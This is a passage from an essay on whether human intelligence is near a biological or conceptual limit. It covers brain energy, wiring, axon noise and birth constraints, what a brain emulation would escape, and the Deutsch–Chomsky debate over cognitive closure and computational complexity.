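Hsu's forecast adds up the effects of gene variants and assumes that living cells could build the resulting brain. But neurons need food and oxygen, their connections take up room, their signals are slow, and the thinnest fibres fire by accident. Scientific American asked several researchers whether human brains are already close to a limit. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian and the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin both expect diminishing returns, though Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light.

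### A bee, a human and an elephant

| | Honeybee | Human | African elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | about 1 milligram | 1.4 kg | about 5 kg |
| Neurons | about 1 million | 86 billion | 257 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | no cortex | 16 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Neurons per gram | about 1 billion | 61 million | 51 million |

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. The human cortex, the folded outer layer that does much of the brain's reasoning, has nearly three times as many neurons as the elephant's. A bee has a million neurons and can find its way through a maze. The biologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that the best predictor of a species' intelligence is the number of neurons in its cortex, together with how fast they work.

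Some limits apply only to one type of brain. A rodent species whose brain is twice as heavy as another's has only about 60 per cent more neurons, because the cells are bigger too. In primates most cells stay small, so a brain twice as heavy has roughly twice as many neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

### Energy, blood and heat

The brain makes up 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. That is about 20 watts, or 410 kilocalories a day. Other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and spend up to eight hours a day finding food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could feed larger brains only because they learned to cook, which makes more of the energy in food available.

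If energy use rose in proportion to size, a brain twice as large would need another 410 kilocalories a day, or about two chocolate bars. Getting that energy to the brain is harder than eating enough food. According to a reply to *The biological intelligence explosion*, a forum post about enhancing humans, a brain using ten times as much energy would need ten times the blood flow, about twice what the whole body gets at rest. Doubling the brain's blood supply would require the heart to pump only 15 to 20 per cent more blood.

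Blood also removes the brain's heat. About 0.75 litres flow through the brain each minute, enough to carry away 20 watts while warming by roughly 0.4°C. If heat and blood flow both doubled, the blood would still warm by roughly 0.4°C. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, cites Cochrane and colleagues' calculation that energy and heat alone are unlikely to limit the brain until it reaches at least ten times its present size.

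### Room for the wiring

If every neuron connected to every other, *U* neurons would need *U*(*U* − 1) connections. Ten neurons would need 90, and a hundred would need 9,900. Brains need fewer because their neurons are grouped into modules, and each module connects to only some of the others. Hofman estimates that a module in the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, enough for a signal to get from any module to any other in about two steps.

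Even so, the wiring takes up a growing share of the brain. Grey matter contains the cell bodies and local connections, while white matter consists of long-distance axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals. Among monkeys, apes and humans, doubling brain size roughly doubles the grey matter but multiplies the white matter by about 2.4. White matter makes up 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and 35 per cent of a human's. If the trend continued, white matter would make up about half of a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, a little over twice the human size.

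Hofman uses the same trend to estimate the best size for a brain. As the brain grows, the cortex and its wiring leave proportionally less room for the other parts, including the cerebellum and brain stem. In his model, these other parts reach their greatest volume when the whole brain is about 3,500 cubic centimetres and disappear at 8,750. He takes 3,500 as the size at which processing capacity peaks, and puts modern humans at about two-thirds of that peak. Cochrane and colleagues, who modelled signal speed and connections instead, estimated that the best size is about twice the present volume and that humans are 20 to 30 per cent below the best performance.

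The two models agree fairly well, but Hofman's relies on an odd measure of how well a brain can think, the volume left for the brain stem and cerebellum. A brain could keep getting cleverer for some time after that volume began to shrink. Both models also assume that a larger brain would keep the present design, and a similar forecast based on rodents would have ruled out the human brain.

### Slower signals

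If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, the distances inside it grow by 26 per cent. A signal that now takes 10 to 30 milliseconds to cross between the two halves of the cortex would take about 13 to 38. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but Balasubramanian told Scientific American that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent.

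The speed of a signal in a bare axon rises with the square root of the axon's width. In a brain with twice the volume, an axon would be 26 per cent longer, so it would have to be 59 per cent wider to carry a signal from end to end in the same time. It would then take up 3.2 times as much space, though the brain has only doubled in volume.

Many long axons have a fatty insulation called myelin. Signals travel along these axons at a speed roughly proportional to the axon's width, so in a brain with twice the volume, they would need to be only 26 per cent wider to keep delays the same. They would also be 26 per cent longer, so each would take up about twice the space. The larger brain would then have room for the same number of long axons as before, but twice as many neurons to connect.

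Larger brains therefore compromise by making only a few axons thick enough to carry signals quickly. Hofman describes research by Wang and colleagues showing that these axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, while most of the others are slower. Some evidence suggests that communication speed matters for human intelligence. In 2009 the neuroscientist Edward Bullmore and his colleagues tested 29 healthy people and found that those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly had the best working memory, the ability to hold several items in mind at once. The study was small, but it suggests that brains of ordinary size differ in the quality of their wiring, and breeders could select for good wiring without enlarging the brain.

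### Noise in thin fibres

Thinner axons would save space, but they are less reliable. A neuron produces its signals by letting charged atoms through ion channels, which are proteins that open and close. Heat jostles the channels, so each opens and closes partly at random. A wide axon has so many channels that the randomness nearly averages out.

White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the typical fluctuation in the current, as a fraction of its average, as

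√((1 − *p*) / (*Np*)),

where *N* is the number of channels and *p* is the chance that any one of them is open. If *p* is 10 per cent, the current through 10,000 channels fluctuates by about 3 per cent, and the current through 100 channels by about 30 per cent.

When an axon has very few channels, one channel opening by accident can trigger a signal that the neuron didn't send. BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* gives a critical width of 0.15 micrometres for these accidental signals in simulations of mammalian cortical axons. *Axon size matters* reports that the rate of accidental signals rises exponentially as axons get thinner.

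In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) estimate that communication breaks down once axons are as thin as 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. They used simulations because axons this thin are very hard to record from. In a simulated squid axon 0.2 micrometres wide, accidental signals appeared about once a second. Each signal carried about 3.5 bits of information at the start of the axon but only 2.6 bits two millimetres further on, because its timing had become less exact. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

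The local branches of neurons in the cortex average 0.3 micrometres in width. Halving that width would cut each branch's volume to a quarter, but it would also slow signals by about 30 per cent and make the branches thin enough for accidental signals to begin. Evolution has therefore left only a little room for thinner wiring.

Shrinking the rest of the neuron causes similar trouble. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports that simulated parts of neurons less than 2 micrometres across fire about 30 times a second without any input. They also seem to have too little room for the mitochondria that would supply the energy for this firing. Adding channels reduces noise but uses more energy, and Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002) found that a certain number of channels uses energy most efficiently. A brain with plenty of food could support more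 channels than that, if its membranes had room for them.

### Birth and childhood

A newborn's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be. The head is about 9.5 centimetres across, and doubling its volume would increase that to about 12, too wide for most mothers to deliver vaginally.

Dog breeders have already gone past this kind of limit. Katy Evans and Vicki Adams reported in 2010 that more than 80 per cent of British bulldog litters were born by caesarean section, largely because breeders had selected for big heads and narrow hips. Caesareans could also allow people to be born with heads too big for the birth canal, though the population would then depend on surgery.

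A larger adult brain also doesn't require a larger head at birth. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, and its growth after birth could last longer. Slow growth used to be dangerous, because a child who took longer to mature was more likely to die before having children. In the hunter-gatherer groups anthropologists have studied, about 40 per cent of children died before 15. Worldwide, the figure is now about 4 or 5 per cent. A longer childhood would still slow a breeding programme by adding years to every generation.

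Hofman doubts that the pelvis limits brain size, since evolution has already lengthened the period of human growth. *Messing with the mind* notes that the volume of the braincase rose from about 450 to 1,350 millilitres in roughly three million years, although bodies grew too. That is less than a hundredth of a millilitre per 25-year generation. Breeders made guppies' brains measurably larger within two generations, so the slow historical rate is weak evidence of how fast selection could work.

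### Why more of one ability might cost another

Myers asked why evolution has not made people cleverer. Some psychologists think natural selection has probably raised each mental ability to the point where the disadvantages of any further gain would outweigh the benefits.

The cost can arise within a single task. Suppose a mathematician is trying one approach after another. Working on an approach for *t* hours yields an average of 1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup> useful ideas, and setting up the next approach takes an hour. Her output per hour is then

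(1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup>) / (*t* + 1).

She gets the most ideas, 0.32 an hour, by giving each approach about 69 minutes. If she gives up after 15 minutes, she gets 0.18 an hour, and if she persists for five hours, she gets 0.17. A drug that made her more persistent would help if she usually gave up too early, but hurt if she already worked for about the right time.

Experiments with stimulants fit this pattern. In 2005 Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved test performance only among volunteers with lower IQs. In 2009 Farah and her colleagues found that amphetamine helped people who did poorly on a word-association test but made the best performers worse.

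A gain in one ability can also harm another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man named Shereshevskii whose memory seemed to have no limit. He had trouble recognising faces, because he remembered every change of expression and couldn't pick out what stayed the same.

These examples are weaker evidence about breeding than about drugs. The mathematician's output depends on more than her persistence. If she had ideas twice as fast and could set up a new approach in half the time, her best output would double. The right amount of persistence would change, but she would be better at mathematics without giving anything up.

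The correlations behind *g* also count against a general trade-off between abilities, since memory and reasoning scores would not rise together if a better memory usually meant worse reasoning. Trade-offs could still exist within each brain if some brains have more resources to divide between abilities, just as rich people can own both bigger houses and better cars even though everyone has to choose how to spend their money.

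### Does the old cost still matter?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test for any supposed improvement to human beings: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Three kinds of answer are reassuring. The improvement may have had a drawback in the past that no longer matters much. People may value it even though it never helped anyone have more surviving children. Or natural selection may have had no way of producing it, or not enough time.

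Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give an example of how much time selection can need. If a variant raises the number of surviving children by 0.1 per cent, it takes 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 copies to half of them. That is about 230,000 years. (They describe the variant as recessive, but the figure fits one that works in a single copy. A recessive variant would take about ten million generations.)

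Energy is less of an obstacle to a larger brain than it once was. Needing extra calories could mean starvation for a hunter-gatherer, but food is now cheap. Cheap food doesn't provide a tenfold blood supply, however, so the case for a moderately larger brain is stronger than the case for an enormous one. Head size is also less of an obstacle, since surgery and safer childhoods have removed most of the danger it once posed.

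Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that people may now benefit from concentrating better, even if they notice less of their surroundings. Ignoring everything except one problem would have made an early human easy prey for a leopard, but it could be very useful in mathematics today. They add that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and nobody needed to read before writing was invented. Natural selection has therefore had little opportunity to improve advanced mathematical ability directly, and it would be surprising if von Neumann's ability were the most that neurons could support.

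The test is less reassuring when nobody knows what the original drawback was. People might get more done if they slept less, but sleep does more than save energy, and biologists don't fully understand what else it does. The test also doesn't help with noise in thin axons, because modern life has not changed how heat affects ion channels.

### How far the limit lies above the human record

Increasing brain size alone would probably raise intelligence somewhat. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and the figure is 0.4 in the 2021 version of their argument. Both are higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 found in most brain-scan studies. One SD of brain volume is about 10 per cent, so doubling the volume would add about 10 SD. If the correlation were entirely due to size causing intelligence, and the effect stayed linear, that would add 2 to 4 SD of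 ability, or 30 to 60 IQ points. Both assumptions are generous, but the best brain size in the models is also about double the present size.

Even if the correlation between brain size and intelligence is as high as 0.4, most of the variation in intelligence between people is unrelated to brain size. Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, less than the average man's. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain weighed about 2,000 grams, and that of Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, weighed about half as much. Breeders could therefore use most of the variation in intelligence without making the brain larger.

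If the most able people were at a biological limit, many others should be bunched just below it, with similar abilities. IQ scores can't reveal this bunching, because test makers fit the scores to a bell curve. But among children in the top 1 per cent for mathematics, those with the highest scores later achieved considerably more than the rest, which suggests that any bunching begins higher up.

The biological limit is therefore probably well above the human record, perhaps by several SD. The physics of neurons gives much less support to Hsu's figure of 33 SD above the average, but doesn't rule it out, because nobody knows how much a brain of roughly the present size could improve with better wiring.

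### What an emulation would escape

An emulated brain needs no blood supply and doesn't have to be born. Its programmers set the signal delays, so it doesn't need thick axons to be fast. They can also give a thin axon more channels than would fit in a living one, or stop channels from opening at random. The computer running it also has limits on heat and delay, but they differ from those of a living brain.

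In an emulated brain, extra connections would still take up memory, and the emulation would start with the original's trade-offs between abilities. If von Neumann gave up on some problems too soon, a copy of his brain would do the same until someone changed it.

Changing a copied brain could be difficult even where the biological reason for a limitation no longer applies. Von Neumann's synapses spent 53 years adjusting to particular signal delays. If programmers shortened only the longest delays, signals that used to arrive together would arrive at different times, and skills that depended on their timing might get worse. Shortening every delay and speeding up every other process in the brain by the same factor would avoid the problem, but that is the same as running the copy faster.

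## Whether anything lies beyond a human kind of mind

An emulation of von Neumann would need no blood supply and have no noisy axons, but it would still think the way people do. If no mind of that kind can understand certain truths, the copy could work on them for a million subjective years without making progress. Breeding might not help either, because the people it produced would probably have the same basic kind of brain as ours. Nobody can measure such a limit the way they can measure signal delay or heritability, so the arguments about it come mostly from philosophy and the theory of computation.

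### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks there is no such limit. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* he claims that people are universal explainers, meaning that a person could explain anything that can be explained at all. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes the reply, which runs roughly:

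1. If a human brain falls short of some other mind, it lacks either speed and memory or something else.
2. People can add speed and memory, as they already do with computers and with pencil and paper.
3. If people lack something else, part of the world makes sense to superhumans and never could to us.
4. That claim is as arbitrary as a belief in the supernatural.
5. So nothing that can be explained is beyond us.

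If Deutsch is right, no mind of any type could understand more than a fast copy with ample memory. Another machine might reach a theory sooner, but the copy could always catch up. The living von Neumann could not always have done so, because he had only 53 years and even his extraordinary memory had limits. Breeding would not expand what humans could eventually understand, though it might help them understand it sooner.

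In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Patel, Deutsch extended step 2 to specialised parts of the brain. Suppose mathematical insight depends on one such part, and someone is born without it. The part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that produced the same ones would do the same job. People could likewise add whatever an alien might use to understand physics beyond quantum mechanics.

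A von Neumann with an alien's physics organ is no longer just a faster von Neumann. In the extreme case, the added organ could be the alien's whole brain, and it would be odd to say that a human had understood the alien's physics. Deutsch's argument applies to a sped-up copy of a human brain only if speed and memory are enough by themselves to understand that physics.

Step 4 is also doubtful. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, yet there is nothing supernatural about it. Deutsch would reply that chimpanzees don't form explanations at all, and that humans gained the general ability in a single jump. But in the book he allows that there could conceivably be levels in between, and assumes only tentatively that there are none. He told Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. He argues that anyone who calls a particular problem insoluble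 should explain why, and that nobody has given a good explanation.

Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could all learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, except for people with brain defects, though they might have to absorb a whole intellectual culture first. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

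That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that intelligence is partly heritable. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker asked Deutsch whether the heritability of traits such as IQ limits his idea, and he answered, "It would if it was true." He didn't need to concede that, because genes could make one person learn ten times as slowly as another even if both could learn any subject. But if Yudkowsky is right that some people could never learn linear algebra, then some human brains are unable to learn certain subjects, and von Neumann's might have been unable to learn a harder one.

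### Following the steps

People sometimes defend Deutsch's conclusion with the simpler fact that a person can in principle carry out any computation a computer can, including a simulation of a superintelligent brain. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other, once it has the other's rules on its tape. A person with enough paper can follow that machine's rules by hand, and so can imitate the others too.

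Simulating a human brain by hand would take far too long in practice. A simulation as detailed as the one of the mouse cortex run on the Fugaku supercomputer would need about 2 × 10²¹ operations for each second of brain activity. Someone who did one operation every ten seconds would need more than 600 trillion years to simulate a single second.

Even someone who finished the simulation might have no idea what the simulated brain had been thinking. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. It could perhaps work out human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, not the ant. Searle similarly imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Philosophers disagree about whether the man and the book together understand Chinese, but the man alone clearly doesn't.

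Someone who understands a proof can explain why it works, rebuild it after forgetting a step, and notice when a step is wrong. A commenter in the discussion of Deutsch observes that a young child can learn to manipulate logical symbols and so could perform every operation in an advanced calculation. The child would not know what any of the steps were for and might not notice if some were missing.

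Mathematics has a mild example of a proof that people can't fully grasp. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them. People understand why checking those cases is enough, but many mathematicians complained that it gave them no insight into why the theorem is true.

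Deutsch distinguishes understanding from computing. In *The Theory of Everything*, he says that understanding depends on having the right concepts and explanations, not on knowing many facts. He also told Patel that an ape's brain could run the program of a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons. On his view, people differ from apes in their software. Turing's proof is about hardware, so it can't show that human software can explain everything.

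The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in the same dialogue that a universal machine can do everything only with unlimited time and computing power. Deutsch answered that such a machine mainly lacks knowledge, since somebody has to create the program for each task. A copied brain running a million times faster would have more time to create that knowledge, but the dispute is over whether it could create all of it.

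### The case for closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky think that every evolved mind is unable to grasp some truths. Philosophers call this cognitive closure. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans can solve, from mysteries, which they can't, and adds that the line could fall elsewhere for another species. A rat, for example, can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct turns come at the prime-numbered junctions.

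Chomsky's general argument has three steps:

1. Human thought depends on a biological organ with a definite structure.
2. A structure that makes some achievements possible rules out others.
3. So there are questions that people can't answer, and perhaps some they can't even ask.

Chomsky compares the mind's limits to the body's, where the genes that make an embryo grow arms also keep it from growing wings. Murphy (2025) quotes him as saying that limits follow if we are "biological organisms, not angels", and that a mind without limits would have no internal structure and so could achieve nothing. Chomsky (2020) still urges people to push against those limits and to look for them by experiment.

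The neuroscientist Andrea Moro, whose conversation with Chomsky appears in The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, published a study in 2003 in which he and his colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of foreign grammar and some invented ones that no human language uses. One invented rule always put the word for "no" in a fixed position in the sentence. As people learned the real rules, activity rose in Broca's area, a part of the brain important for language. It did not rise in that way for the invented rules. This is good evidence that the language faculty has a structure that suits some rules and not others. But the volunteers still learned the invented rules, presumably as they would learn a puzzle, so a limit on the language faculty may not be a limit on the whole mind.

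A mind's fixed structure is also weaker evidence than it seems that some ideas are closed to it. A computer processor has a fixed structure and a short list of basic instructions, yet with enough memory it can run any program, though its structure makes some of them slow. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop, but that limit applies to all computers. Chomsky's argument makes it very likely that human minds have limits of some sort, but it doesn't show that another mind could go beyond them.

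McGinn has a more specific argument, about consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience. People can observe their experience by looking inward, but this doesn't show them the brain. Their senses and instruments show them the brain's cells and chemicals in space, but no experience, and theories that explain these observations will never need to mention experience. He concludes that people never form the concept that would connect the brain to experience, although another type of mind might find it obvious.

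This meets Deutsch's demand for an explanation of why a problem is insoluble, without invoking anything supernatural. The claim about theories is doubtful, though. Scientists have often formed concepts that did not come directly from observation, such as curved space, and neuroscientists can try to explain people's reports of their experiences alongside the brain scans. McGinn extends the idea to free will, personal identity and the nature of meaning, which philosophers have also debated for centuries without agreeing.

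### The trouble with examples

People who believe some questions are closed to the human mind can name such a question but can't give its answer. An unanswered question may be closed to us, very hard, or badly put, and our failure to answer it doesn't show which. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Wiles succeeded.

Chomsky's main example, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020), is gravity. Early modern scientists hoped to explain the world as a machine whose parts push one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without contact, which Newton himself found absurd. On Chomsky's reading, scientists never made sense of this and lowered their aim from understanding the world to finding theories they could understand.

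Deutsch uses the same subject to support the opposite view. Nobody could memorise every observation of the planets, he says, but many astrophysicists understand planetary motion as fully as anyone does, because Einstein's general relativity covers it all. In that theory, which students learn every year, gravity no longer acts instantly across empty space. People can use the theory to explain and predict, and they can find mistakes in it, though perhaps they can't picture curved space-time as they picture gears. If that counts as understanding, gravity is a poor example of a mystery beyond human understanding.

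Deutsch's view has a similar problem. A commenter points out that if there is something no human can think of, no human will ever think of it, so our never having met such a thing proves nothing. A fast copy could provide some evidence. If it explained consciousness, McGinn would be wrong. If it worked on the question for a thousand subjective years with a good memory and made no progress, cognitive closure would look more likely, though the copy might just need more time.

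### What a bigger brain might grasp

Wolfram's view falls somewhere between Deutsch's and Chomsky's. Astronomers can forecast an eclipse a century ahead without working out where the Moon will be on every day until then. For many other systems, including some with very simple rules, the only general way to learn what they will do is to go through every step, which Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. He argues that even these systems contain pockets of regularity where shortcuts exist, and that science progresses by finding them. A bigger brain could hold more of these pockets in mind and build longer chains of abstraction from them, but no finite brain could find them all.

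Wolfram suspects that some things are beyond any mind resembling a brain. Combinators, a notation that logicians invented about a century ago, reduce all computation to rearranging a few symbols, and hardly anyone can follow even simple arithmetic written that way. Other difficulties seem to depend on the size of the task. People can fly helicopters, but according to Wolfram they could not fly quadcopters until computers took over most of the work, because there were too many things to control at once. That example fits Deutsch's view fairly well, since people overcame the difficulty by adding a machine.

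Wolfram's experience also gives Deutsch some support. He finds that most higher abstractions, once he understands them, involve the same patterns of reasoning as lower ones. People now need only education to learn some ideas in his programming language that seemed obscure forty years ago. He also expects a bigger brain of the same kind to discover the same core laws of physics, which he thinks follow from having limited computing power and a single stream of experience. That last claim depends on his theory of physics, which few physicists have taken up.

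On the other hand, he compares a person listening to a bigger brain with a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and catches only "sit" or "fetch". He thinks the bigger brain could probably give us a simplified version of its ideas, much as a physicist can describe black holes to a child. The child may grow up and learn the full theory, but nobody knows whether an adult human given a thousand extra years could fully learn the bigger brain's ideas.

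### Did evolution stop at the top?

Miles, in *We’re as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a 2024 article in Philosophy Now, argues that nothing in nature will ever be much more intelligent than we are:

1. Clever animals are good at cheating each other, so their groups stay small.
2. Small groups can't develop writing, scholarship or advanced thought.
3. Humans escaped when their brains became complex enough to share ideas, which let culture hold very large groups together.
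4. From then on, behaviour depended on culture, so natural selection could no longer raise intelligence.
5. The same would happen to any other species that got this far.

He concludes that intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of around 100, however old their civilisation.

Step 4 is the weak one. Natural selection continues wherever genes affect how many surviving children people have, and culture can change which genes those are. For instance, after some populations took up dairy farming, gene variants that let adults digest milk became common. Culture might have ended selection for intelligence, but to show that, Miles would need evidence about who had more children.

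Even if he is right, the argument is about what evolution produces without interference. Breeders would supply the missing selection, and engineers who copied a brain wouldn't need it. Bostrom also thinks that humans became just clever enough to start a civilisation, but he takes that as a sign that greater intelligence than ours is possible.

### Problems that outgrow any speed-up

Some problems are too big for any kind of mind. Suppose a puzzle consists of yes-or-no variables, and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. Each extra variable doubles the work. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a copied brain running a million times faster than the original could handle only about 20 more variables in the same time. At 10,000 times the original's speed, it could handle 13 more. All 5 × 10²⁸ processors in the corrected version of Sandberg's Zeus could together handle about 95 more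 variables than one of them could alone.

Speed helps far more when the work grows less steeply with the size of the problem. The table shows what a million-fold speed-up does for someone whose limit is a problem of size 50.

| How the work grows with size *n* | Largest manageable size after the speed-up |
|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | 50 million |
| In proportion to *n*² | 50,000 |
| In proportion to *n*³ | 5,000 |
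| Doubling with each step (2<sup>*n*</sup>) | 70 |

The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of arithmetic to argue against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, he wrote, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The square root of two is about 1.4, which is 70 per cent of two. Gwern replies that the machine could produce an equally intelligent one by copying itself.

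Gwern's broader reply is that results about steep growth usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns home. With 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, yet researchers have found the exact shortest route for a problem of that size. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Their methods examine only a tiny fraction of the possible routes.

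People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow barcodes on the floor. Von Neumann reportedly proposed doing this with the weather by predicting the stable processes and controlling the unstable ones.

Approximation doesn't always work. A secret key that is almost right usually unlocks nothing, so if the only way to break a code is to try keys, a million-fold speed-up makes a 128-bit key equivalent to a 108-bit one. But as Gwern notes, intelligence agencies mostly read encrypted messages by stealing keys, planting bugs and exploiting careless programming.

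Complexity therefore limits what a copied genius could do, as Deutsch accepts when he says that some travelling salesman problems would take longer to solve than the universe will last. But it gives no reason to think that human achievements so far are close to that limit. It also doesn't close any subject to humans in particular, because the work would grow just as fast for a mind of another type.

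### Machines that outperform people

In some fields, machines already outperform the best humans, so human performance there is not the physical limit. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was 2,882, while Gwern gives the program Komodo a rating of 3,358 in 2016, enough to score about 94 per cent against him. Programs also overtook the best Go players, and Gwern reports that by 2018 adding a human partner no longer improved their play. By 2026 AI systems were also producing new mathematical proofs, though finding a proof before any person does is weaker evidence than beating the world's best player. None of these systems is a living brain, so they don't test the biological limit. They also leave open whether some ideas are beyond the human kind of mind, as long as people can still check the results. Grandmasters can often work out afterwards why a program's move was good, and mathematicians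 can study a machine's proof until they understand it, which suggests that the ideas were within human reach and only hard to find. Better evidence of ideas beyond human minds would be a theory whose predictions people could confirm but which nobody could learn, even with the machine as a patient teacher and a thousand subjective years to study it.
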